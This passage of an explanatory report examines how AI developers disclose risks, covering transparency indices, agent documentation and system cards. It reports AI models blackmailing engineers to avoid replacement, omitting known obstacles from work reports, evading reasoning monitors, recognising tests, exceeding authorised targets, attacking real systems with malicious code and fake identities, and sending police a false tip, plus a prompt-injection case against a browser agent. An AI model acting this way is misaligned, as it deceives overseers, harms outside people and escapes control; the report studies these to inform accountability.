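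A model designer at a US company made the clearest admission, saying that bias was not a priority and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". This remark was about the speaker's own company, unlike the one that companies avoid environmental reporting so as not to look bad. The designer also said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another company employee also cited regulation, along with wanting to understand a product's risks before deciding whether to accept them.

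Concern for reputation can also encourage testing. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic output because their managers understand it as a reputational risk, whereas bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them. Sensitive content was the most consistently reported dimension, which fits this explanation. A start-up employee explained the pattern differently, saying that researchers had developed better ways to measure sensitive content.

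Several participants described practical obstacles. The university researcher said that some biases depend so much on context that no evaluations exist for them. A company evaluator complained that meaningful tests were lacking and that new ones took time to design, and someone at a non-profit cited a shortage of research staff. Another non-profit employee explained that a developer renting computers may be unable to calculate its emissions, because these depend on the local electricity supply and some providers refuse to disclose even a data centre's zip code.

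These interviews are among the few direct sources on motive, but they are weaker evidence for the decline itself because the interview guide called for showing participants the charts before asking why the trends were occurring. The question about barriers also included possible answers, such as legal risk and harm to reputation. The admission about downplaying bias is more convincing because it is specific and doesn't flatter the speaker's employer.

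### Which gaps come from difficulty and which from choice

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in privacy and moderation labour to a lack of reliable methods, but argue that developers choose not to report environmental impacts. They point out that developers used to report these impacts, which shows that they can, and argue that they stopped when their incentives changed. This is persuasive for a company like Google, which runs its own data centres and gave environmental details for Gemma but none for Gemini at release, but less so for a small developer that rents its computers. Partnership on AI also found that providers report environmental impacts in different ways and called for standards, so difficulty explains part of this gap too.

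The same argument weakens the paper's explanation for the other two gaps. Google's report on PaLM 2 in May 2023 earned 3 for both privacy and moderation labour. Google's labour grade then fell to 2 for Gemini 1.0, 1 for Gemini 1.5, and 0 for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. If earlier reporting shows that a company can disclose its environmental impact, earlier reporting on labour should show that it can disclose that too. Much of the labour information doesn't require a new test. A developer can usually find out how many people its contractors employed, in which countries and at what pay, even if measuring the psychological harm to moderators is difficult.

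Google again scored 3 on privacy, for Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.5, so useful tests exist, but it is still hard to measure everything a large model might leak. Bias is also hard to evaluate completely because it depends on context, yet Meta published detailed results for three earlier models before its coverage shrank.

The participants' proposed remedies reflect these different causes. The company evaluator wanted a good framework and automated tools, which would help developers who lack usable tests. A non-profit participant thought better reporting would require legislation. The paper also suggests safe harbours, which would protect developers from some of the legal consequences of disclosing a problem. Better tools alone would probably do little for a company that already has the results and doesn't want to publish them.

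## Two transparency indices for AI developers

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, includes matching questions about capabilities and risks for the same companies, which allows a comparison that the social impact study did not. In the 2025 edition, 12 of 13 companies published capability results when they released their main model, but only four published risk results. The AI Agent Index found a smaller gap among AI agents, mainly because most of their developers publish few test results of any kind.

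### How a company earns points

Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question, and a company's score is the number of yes answers it gets. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions are about what goes into a model (such as training data and computing power), 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about its use after release.

The team publishes its reasons for each decision. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, OpenAI earned a point for naming the program that collects its web data and explaining how site owners can block it. It earned nothing for writing that it used "rigorous filtering" on its training data, because the scorers wanted a list of methods. A company can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the information itself. For example, a company that can't get energy figures from its cloud provider can earn the energy point by explaining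 what it lacks and why.

Wan and colleagues asked companies to fill in a report covering all 100 indicators, and wrote the reports themselves for six important companies that did not. Two members of the team then scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to the scores, and many followed up with emails and meetings. The average score rose by 9.7 points during this stage.

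That is a large change relative to a final average of 41, and it suggests that outside readers can easily miss information. The researchers also tried a search program running on Anthropic's Claude 4. For the six companies without their own reports, the program found relevant material the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed material the team had found on an average of eight. The final reports combined the results of both searches. In a less thorough audit, a company could easily get a zero on an indicator because nobody had found the right page.

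### Why the fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the reports | The index team | The companies | Seven companies; the index team for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same indicators as the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition replaced or rewrote almost all of them, often to make them stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", and "text generation" might count as one capability. The new rules require a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained for in the later stages of development.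 A company that published the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore lose points.

The companies in the index also changed. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, which accounts for a third of the headline fall. The rest came from the change in membership, as five companies that had averaged more than 60 left and four that averaged 21.5 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) joined.

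Even the fall from 55 to 49 partly reflects who prepared the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025, when Mistral's score dropped by 37 points. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years lost less than two points on average, but some of their scores changed much more. Five scored lower, including Meta, which lost 29 points, and OpenAI, which lost 14. IBM gained 31 points, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

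The drop in participation is easier to interpret. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team approached submitted a report, compared with seven of 23 in 2025. One company that declined said its staff were too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to businesses.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and the others averaged 25. Part of this gap exists because a company could use its report to publish something for the first time. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies without their own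 reports seem less open, but the difference is probably smaller than the gap in total scores.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. It even published that its model cost about $10 million to build. The score also reflects careful preparation, since almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the researchers' examples. The Stanford groups behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say did not affect the scoring.

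### Capabilities and risks on matching indicators

In 2023 and 2024, limitations had their own group of indicators. The 2025 edition merged them with the indicators on risks and trustworthiness into a single "risks" group. This makes it impossible to repeat the 2023 comparison, in which companies scored almost as well on limitations as on capabilities. A company can now earn the point for listing risks by describing how criminals might misuse its model, without mentioning that the model makes more mistakes in some languages.

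The new indicators do have one advantage. Three of them come in matching pairs, one for capabilities and one for risks.

| What the company published | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| A taxonomy, or organised list | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Evaluation results at release | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat the evaluation | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| All three | 21 of 39 | 14 of 39 |

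The gap between capability and risk reporting is almost entirely in evaluation results. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published both capability and risk results at release. Eight companies published only capability results, Midjourney published neither, and no company published only risk results. More companies listed risks than capabilities, but the capability question was stricter because it covered only what the company had specifically trained the model to do. Almost no company published enough for an outsider to repeat either kind of evaluation.

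The index's own averages for the two groups make the difference look smaller, at 40% for capabilities and 32% for risks. The capability group includes a question about overlap between training and test data, on which every company scored zero. The risk group includes two questions about outside evaluators that have no equivalent in the capability group.

The balance between capabilities and risks also varies by company, based on each one's points on the three pairs in the published scores. Eight companies scored higher on capabilities than on risks, while Google, IBM and Midjourney scored the same on both. Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher on risks because they published a list of risks but no qualifying list of the capabilities they had trained for.

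Both questions in the evaluation count cover only results published at release, so a company that published safety results a month later would get no credit. The four companies that earned the risk point also did not necessarily report anything unfavourable. IBM published useful scores for its model, but a company would have little reason to hide them. The scores covered seven kinds of harm, from violence to leaks of personal information, and all fell between 0.81 and 0.87 on a scale where higher is better.

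Companies' reporting on safeguards follows a similar pattern. Eight of the 13 listed the measures they added to the model in the later stages of training, and five explained which risk each measure addressed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their measures worked, and no company published enough for others to repeat the tests. A company risks little by describing a safeguard, but publishing a test of it might reveal that it fails.

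### What the AI Agent Index found

An AI agent may open websites, edit files or send messages, so a mistake can cause harm before anyone reads its output. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer and colleagues, published in February 2026) covers 30 widely used or commercially important agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve are chat products such as ChatGPT Agent, five mainly operate a web browser or a device, and 13 let businesses automate office work.

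The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, including its price and safety testing. They relied on public documents and companies' corrections, and did not test the agents' behaviour. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team resolved disagreements in 37 of the 1,350 fields.

Across the index, 227 fields had no public information, including 135 safety fields. If both counts treat blanks the same way, only about 8% of the non-safety fields were empty. But many non-safety fields hold simple facts that any seller would publish, such as a release date, so this difference is weak evidence of whether companies prefer to report good news. Comparing test results is more useful for answering that question.

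| What the developer published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Capability benchmark results | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |

Developers published capability results for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five. This gap is much smaller than the 12 to four among model developers. The other 21 agents had no published capability benchmarks. Buyers of these products mostly have to rely on descriptions and demonstrations.

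The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Some developers mention a test but omit the details that would make it useful. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it did not publish the firm's methods or findings. At least ten agents had a safety framework but no published internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of safetywashing, in which companies publish general principles and disclose the evidence selectively. But public documents don't show whether a developer withheld results or never ran the tests, so the index can't prove that the disclosure was selective.

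Business agents had the most gaps, with no information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. In the other index, by contrast, companies that sell to businesses scored highest. One reason for the gaps may be that makers of business agents tend to treat safety as data security and legal compliance. They often publish security certificates, which cover how the company protects a customer's records but not how often an agent sends the wrong message.

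The developers with the most information in the index were large AI companies. The index had entries in all eight safety fields for Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only one each for Manus and Moonshot AI's agent. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only one had a published safety framework. The researchers caution that the other companies may have unpublished internal policies.

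### Whether a model's system card covers the agent

The safety figures for agents may be too harsh, because the index records only information about the agent itself. Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish long safety reports. A small company that builds an agent on Claude could reasonably object that Anthropic has already tested the most important component, and that repeating those tests would waste money.

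Staufer and colleagues reply that an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory, how it plans, and which actions it may take without permission. A developer can change all of these without changing the model. The researchers warn that a regulator or buyer who reads only the model's documentation may get false assurance, because no single company is clearly responsible for testing the finished product.

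Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, is a good example. In 2025, security researchers found that hidden instructions on a web page could make Comet carry out commands, and that a specially written link could extract data from a user's connected accounts. These attacks, known as prompt injection, are dangerous because Comet reads untrusted pages while it has access to private information. Testing the model in an ordinary chat would not measure that danger. The index found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, even though Comet was among the most autonomous agents it covered. Perplexity had, however, published research on defending against such attacks.

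The objection is stronger for other risks. If a model has learned to refuse requests for help with making a weapon, an agent built on it will probably refuse some of them too, so the model's system card is relevant evidence. The safety of most agents is therefore more accurately described as partly documented than as undocumented. But a buyer can't tell how much of the model's testing still applies unless the agent's developer explains what it changed. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards of their own, and all four come from companies that also make the underlying model.

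### Whether scoring changes what companies publish

The best evidence that public scoring leads companies to disclose more comes from 2024, when the Foundation Model Transparency Index first asked companies to submit reports. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company also scored in 2023 released some. New information accounted for about half of the points scored by AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. The companies published this information in answer to the index's questions, so some of it probably would not have appeared otherwise.

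The index had a smaller effect in 2025. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their flagship models from theft. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the White House such protections, 11 had published nothing about them by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to their index, though the two studies covered different groups of companies.

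Some of the gains did not last. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the size of its training data and the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 model, though it still took part in the index and had the third-highest score. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It also explained in its GPT-4 system card how it detected and punished misuse, but disclosed much less about this in the system card for o3, the model scored in 2025. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published no similar list or technical report for Llama 4.

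These cases are better evidence of declining openness than the fall in the average, because they compare the same company's answers on the same subject. They also show that a company can decide again what to publish with each new model. Losing a few points seems to have been acceptable, at least to the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top.

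IBM and Writer may have improved because their customers are mainly businesses. Businesses that build on a model take on some of its legal and practical risks, so they have more reason than ordinary users to ask about training data and safeguards. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, and a score of 95 supports that message. If so, the index helps companies that already want to advertise their transparency and has much less influence on the rest. However, Amazon's agents and models are also mainly for businesses, and it scored only 39.

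The information that companies released in 2024 was also fairly easy to disclose. Most of it concerned computing power, usage policies and human labour in training data, and several companies only clarified that they used no such labour. Wan and colleagues give no example of a company publishing a bad test result in response to the index. Most of the later withdrawals don't look like attempts to hide a fault either, since the name of a cloud provider doesn't show how well a model works. The index has had some success in getting companies to publish facts about themselves, but there is little evidence that it makes them more candid about failures.

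Scoring has, however, led some companies to say openly that they are withholding information. In 2025, Amazon acknowledged withholding information on 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. Google gave reasons for some of these, including trade secrets and the risk of attackers tampering with training data. Anthropic's entry lists the information for 27 indicators as proprietary. Readers can't check these reasons, but an explicit refusal is more useful than silence because it shows that the auditor didn't miss something.

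The AI Agent Index has had less visible effect so far. Few developers commented on their entries, and a smaller share responded than for the 2024 edition. The researchers attribute the drop to the 2024 edition having included more academic projects, whose developers often replied. They also changed the selection rules and many of the questions, so comparing the two editions doesn't show a reliable trend.

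New laws will make it harder to tell how much scoring developers changes what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a separate scorecard from a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, still the latest on the index's website, predicts that the next edition will show more openness about training data, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. If scores on those questions rise, the law will be a more likely cause than the index.

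## System cards for the most capable models

OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the four companies that earned the index's point for publishing risk results at release, and both publish them in system cards. Recent cards contain some of the least flattering statements any AI company makes about its own products. Launch posts are more flattering, even where they admit the same problem, and many customers will read only the post or a news story about it.

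### When cards appear and how long they are

In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a well-known model without first publishing a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing that first release as experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not write a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a brief card in August. Google and OpenAI could both defend releasing a model without a card because each company decided for itself which releases needed one.

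OpenAI published its system cards promptly in autumn 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day of the launch, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, the day customers got access to the models. In between, the company published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an interim update. xAI's documentation has improved too. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* by Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, and its companion website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, dates that model to August 2026.

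Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards for their comparison. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which takes roughly two hours to read. Given that average, no more than 15 of the 22 documents can have been system cards, so some releases came with much shorter documents. Anthropic's documents were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words.

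The length of a system card is a poor guide to how candid it is. Some cards consist mainly of capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests and the model's behaviour. Even someone who reads two cards in full may not find comparable figures for how often each model hides its mistakes.

### The launch post and system card for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch post of November 2026, opens by promising better results at lower cost. Sections on professional documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity come before the one on safety and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer and users intend), and prices come last. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), a news summary of the post, lists these claims among others for Astra, the more capable of the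 two models:

- 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost
- 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test, at 5% of the cost
- 9 percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra on a science benchmark, also at less than a third of the cost
- more than twice Fable 5.2's pass rate on a set of legal assignments, at about a sixth of the cost

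OpenAI did qualify one of these, noting that Fable 5.2's published results on Agents' Last Exam exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model.

The system card opens with seven highlights, a different selection from the news summary's. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, one of a series of very long reviews of such cards. The table compares the two selections.

| Finding | Highlights of the system card | Newsroom America's summary of the post |
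|---|---|---|
| Greater cybersecurity capability | Yes | Yes |
| "High" rating for AI self-improvement, a first for a model OpenAI has released | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger protection against other developers copying the model through its output | Yes | No |
| More likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work | Yes | No |
| Weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals), prompting OpenAI to adjust what the models refuse | Yes | No |
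| More signs of recognising that it is in a test | Yes | No |
| Better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning | Yes | No |
| Safeguards that block some legitimate security work | No | Yes |

OpenAI did include the finding about obstacles in its launch post. It reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. It added that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. So at least one of the four unfavourable findings appeared in the post but not in the news summary.

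This finding matters to buyers because it qualifies the post's main selling point. Someone who gives a model a day of professional work needs to know whether the output will disclose missing information, such as sales figures the model never found. The wording is also milder in the parts more people are likely to read. The OpenAI card has a section called "Blocker Deception", but its highlights describe models that "omit known obstacles".

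The news reported the ratings for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is above "High" on its scale. That is alarming for a security official, but a customer also learns from it that the model is extremely good with software. An auditor who counted such ratings as bad news would make launch posts look more balanced than they are.

### An admission without a number

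OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch post for the previous model, included an unfavourable finding but gave it much less detail than the good ones. The post called the model the smartest and best aligned in the world. The main support for the alignment claim was an internal benchmark of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%, where lower is better, against 22.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and between 9.5% and 18.3% for three Claude models. The table has a column for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash but no score.

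Further down in the post, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. Developers read this reasoning to catch a model planning something it shouldn't do, so making it harder to monitor weakens one of their main safeguards. OpenAI explained the likely cause and wrote that it took the decline seriously, but it gave no figure, and none of the six rows in the post's table of alignment results covers monitoring.

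The figures are in the system card, where the chapter on monitoring starts on page 43 and runs for about 28 pages. On the social impact study's 0–3 depth scale, the admission in the post would probably score 1, while most of the favourable alignment results would score at least 2. Disclosing the problem is better than omitting it, but readers of the post can't tell whether it is slight or severe.

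The worst results in the post are for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was replacing. In one test with very difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after a security incident, so it could not have published the result when GPT-5.6 Sol came out, but it released the figure at a time when it made a new product look good.

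Mowshowitz disputes the description of GPT-6 Astra as well aligned, writing that it "seemed pretty misaligned to me". Both judgments can be right, since a model can beat its rivals on OpenAI's tests and still misbehave more than a user should accept. Mowshowitz also doubts that similar scores from one model to the next are reassuring, because newer models are more likely to recognise a test and behave well during it. The November card gives this worry some support, since on some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors than GPT-6 Astra, which had been harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

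### Two accounts of the Mythos 5 incident

A launch post and a system card come from the same company, but in October 2026, Anthropic and an outside evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), each published an analysis of the same episode. In July, UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well models could break into simulated computer networks when some of them began acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

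UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The basic facts in the two October accounts match. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Adding GPT-5.6 Sol's single run gives the institute's total of ten. Both organisations say the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards.

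Anthropic's wording became much harsher over time. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted its first statement, which presented the incident as a reason for "a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely and so put the emphasis on testing, and partly on the tester. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic was calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and describing it as worse than the model's earlier misbehaviour.

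The institute used milder language about harm than Anthropic did. Anthropic wrote that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that "no real-world harm was caused", although in August the institute had claimed only that it had found no evidence of harm. This does not fit a simple theory that developers soften problems and outsiders expose them.

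The accounts differ more in how they explain the behaviour. Anthropic replayed the episode many times without a live connection, and Bot Mutiny gives the results. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might suffer, the model began the attack in 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up a kind of momentum.

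The institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. According to Bot Mutiny, its mistakes about this all permitted the attack. The institute said this might be motivated reasoning, but it lacked the training information to confirm it. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's 13% figure, because adding a concern to the model's reasoning is a different intervention from giving it better evidence about the target.

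They disagree most sharply about Anthropic's newer models, which began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. The institute pointed out that the newer models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, which may be why they behaved well. The first explanation is more convenient for a company selling those models. But Anthropic also published limits to its method, including that it had tested the other models on a transcript Mythos 5 had produced.

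Anthropic and UK AISI both had an interest in how the incident was described. Anthropic judged one aspect of it less severe because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first, and a mistake in the institute's instructions had made success by those methods "very difficult, if not impossible". UK AISI had admitted the mistake in August, but added that in some runs the agent misbehaved even with the instructions it needed. The institute's October report covers only alignment, and leaves its own lapses in security and monitoring, as well as the conduct of GPT-5.6 Sol, to other documents. Someone who read only that report would get a poor idea of how much the institute had contributed to the incident.

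Together, the two October accounts are franker than a sceptic about company reporting might expect. But the institute had already made the incident public, so the accounts are weak evidence of what Anthropic would have published unprompted.

### Bad news that companies volunteered

A better test is whether companies disclose failures that outsiders would have struggled to find. Anthropic did so a month before its report on the Mythos 5 incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company had disclosed three of them in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It then discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which few outsiders could have known, and that these contained a fourth incident, from January. It widened the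 search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases that were as serious.

In October 2026, Google described a mistake in its training that had made a model's shortcuts less visible. The admission was especially awkward because a model that conceals its shortcuts can look better behaved than one that mentions them, and Google could have left that impression uncorrected.

OpenAI's November card for a child-safety classifier is the clearest example because it quantifies a failure with obvious victims. The classifier estimates whether a new image shows child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The share of images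 it missed was therefore two and a half to four times as large for Black children as for the other groups.

OpenAI broke the results down by estimated age, race and sex, as Mitchell and colleagues had recommended in 2018, though it could have published a single average like the developer of the invented translation model. Mitchell also co-wrote the article praising the card. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps in competing classifiers, but nobody can check because the other developers publish no cards. A buyer comparing published evidence would find a serious racial disparity in OpenAI's classifier and no information about the others.

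These cases show that AI companies don't systematically hide whatever makes them look bad. Companies may still find it easier to disclose a failure when they can share the blame or point to a repair. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and misconfigured, and OpenAI's classifier depends on data from other organisations. The decline in monitorability is an exception, since OpenAI reported it twice even though, in Mowshowitz's view, the company has no apparent plan to fix it.

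### Whether candour brings worse press than silence

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is the best-known case of a frank report leading to bad publicity. Anthropic had tested the model in a fictional office, where it read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", didn't mention that the scenario was fictional.

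A month later, Anthropic ran a similar test on 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The behaviour was not unique to Claude, but the original story was about Claude because Anthropic had tested for blackmail and published what it found. GPT-4.1 had a similar tendency but no system card.

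Missing system cards also drew complaints. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without one, and 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a safety pledge with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But missing documents make a less interesting news story than blackmail, so an executive who cared only about headlines could reasonably have concluded that publishing a card late was less risky than describing a model's problems frankly.

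Specialists have tended to praise developers for candour. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI "kudos" for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the self-improvement threshold, and approved of its plain reporting on jailbreaks, but found the monitoring results alarming. Rodriguez and colleagues called the child-safety card a great step forward, but in the same article described its disparities as a serious concern.

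The timing of a disclosure can also do more damage than its content. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide during a test. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A few prominent stories suggest why a company might fear publishing a vivid result, though they can't establish how the press usually behaves. Rodriguez and colleagues say that fear of criticism, or even legal liability, is a major obstacle to openness inside companies.

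### Judgments that outsiders cannot check

Readers may have to take the most important conclusions of even a long and candid card on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes this argument about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra works with METR, a non-profit that investigates such risks, but writes in a personal capacity. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

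Cotra's argument conflicts with the usual call for outside auditors to verify what companies claim. She also points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on them. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

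She expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge whether an outside evaluator had been competent or merely friendly to the company.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim about the best-aligned model in the world, because the 2.4% behind it comes from an internal benchmark whose tasks they can't examine or rerun. OpenAI explained how it had tried to make the comparison fair, but the precise figure still makes the claim look more checkable than it is. The danger ratings are also hard to check. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's biological test results and doubted that the new models deserved the "Critical" rating, but was not confident that they didn't.

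Even advocates of full transparency find it difficult. Cotra acknowledges that METR published a methodology for one of its own investigations but not its prompts or code, and that investigators have to accept some redactions to protect companies' intellectual property. METR would also gain work and influence if companies took her advice, which is a reason to look closely at the proposal but doesn't weaken her argument.

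Outsiders know least about the models that AI companies use for their own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that write a company's code, generate training data or help evaluate other models. A flaw in such a model could corrupt its successors before any customer sees them. Some recent laws require reports on internal use but, according to the paper, do not specify what developers should publish.

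It proposes that developers answer questions of four kinds:

- capabilities, such as how internal models differ from public ones
- usage, such as how long a model works without human direction and what share of changes to training systems an expert reviews
- safeguards, including whether the developer has tried to get the model past its own monitors
- governance, such as who has access and which uses the company forbids

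OpenAI's recent system cards have a short section on internal deployment. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, it takes up only part of page 7.

Charnock and colleagues take the reasons for withholding such details seriously. A description of how a company uses its models could give away its working methods, and news that it had shifted more computing power to internal research might push rivals to speed up. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Regular testing is also expensive. For most of these problems, they propose that companies publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements. They also suggest delaying some announcements and reporting benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

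There is some evidence that confidential access can work. The paper describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. But confidentiality mainly helps a company that is worried about competitors or attackers. Charnock and colleagues concede that it can't fully remove the fear of embarrassment, because what the company shows a regulator or evaluator may still trouble them. If a developer lets its models work for days with little human review, a confidentiality agreement will protect its methods but won't make the practice look better.

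## Which benchmark scores get published

An accurate benchmark score can still mislead readers if the developer measured many scores and published only the best one. The developer may have tried several versions of a model, wordings of the instructions, test settings or benchmarks. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which scores higher on each. Each model will score higher on about ten, so either developer could make its model look better by publishing only those results.

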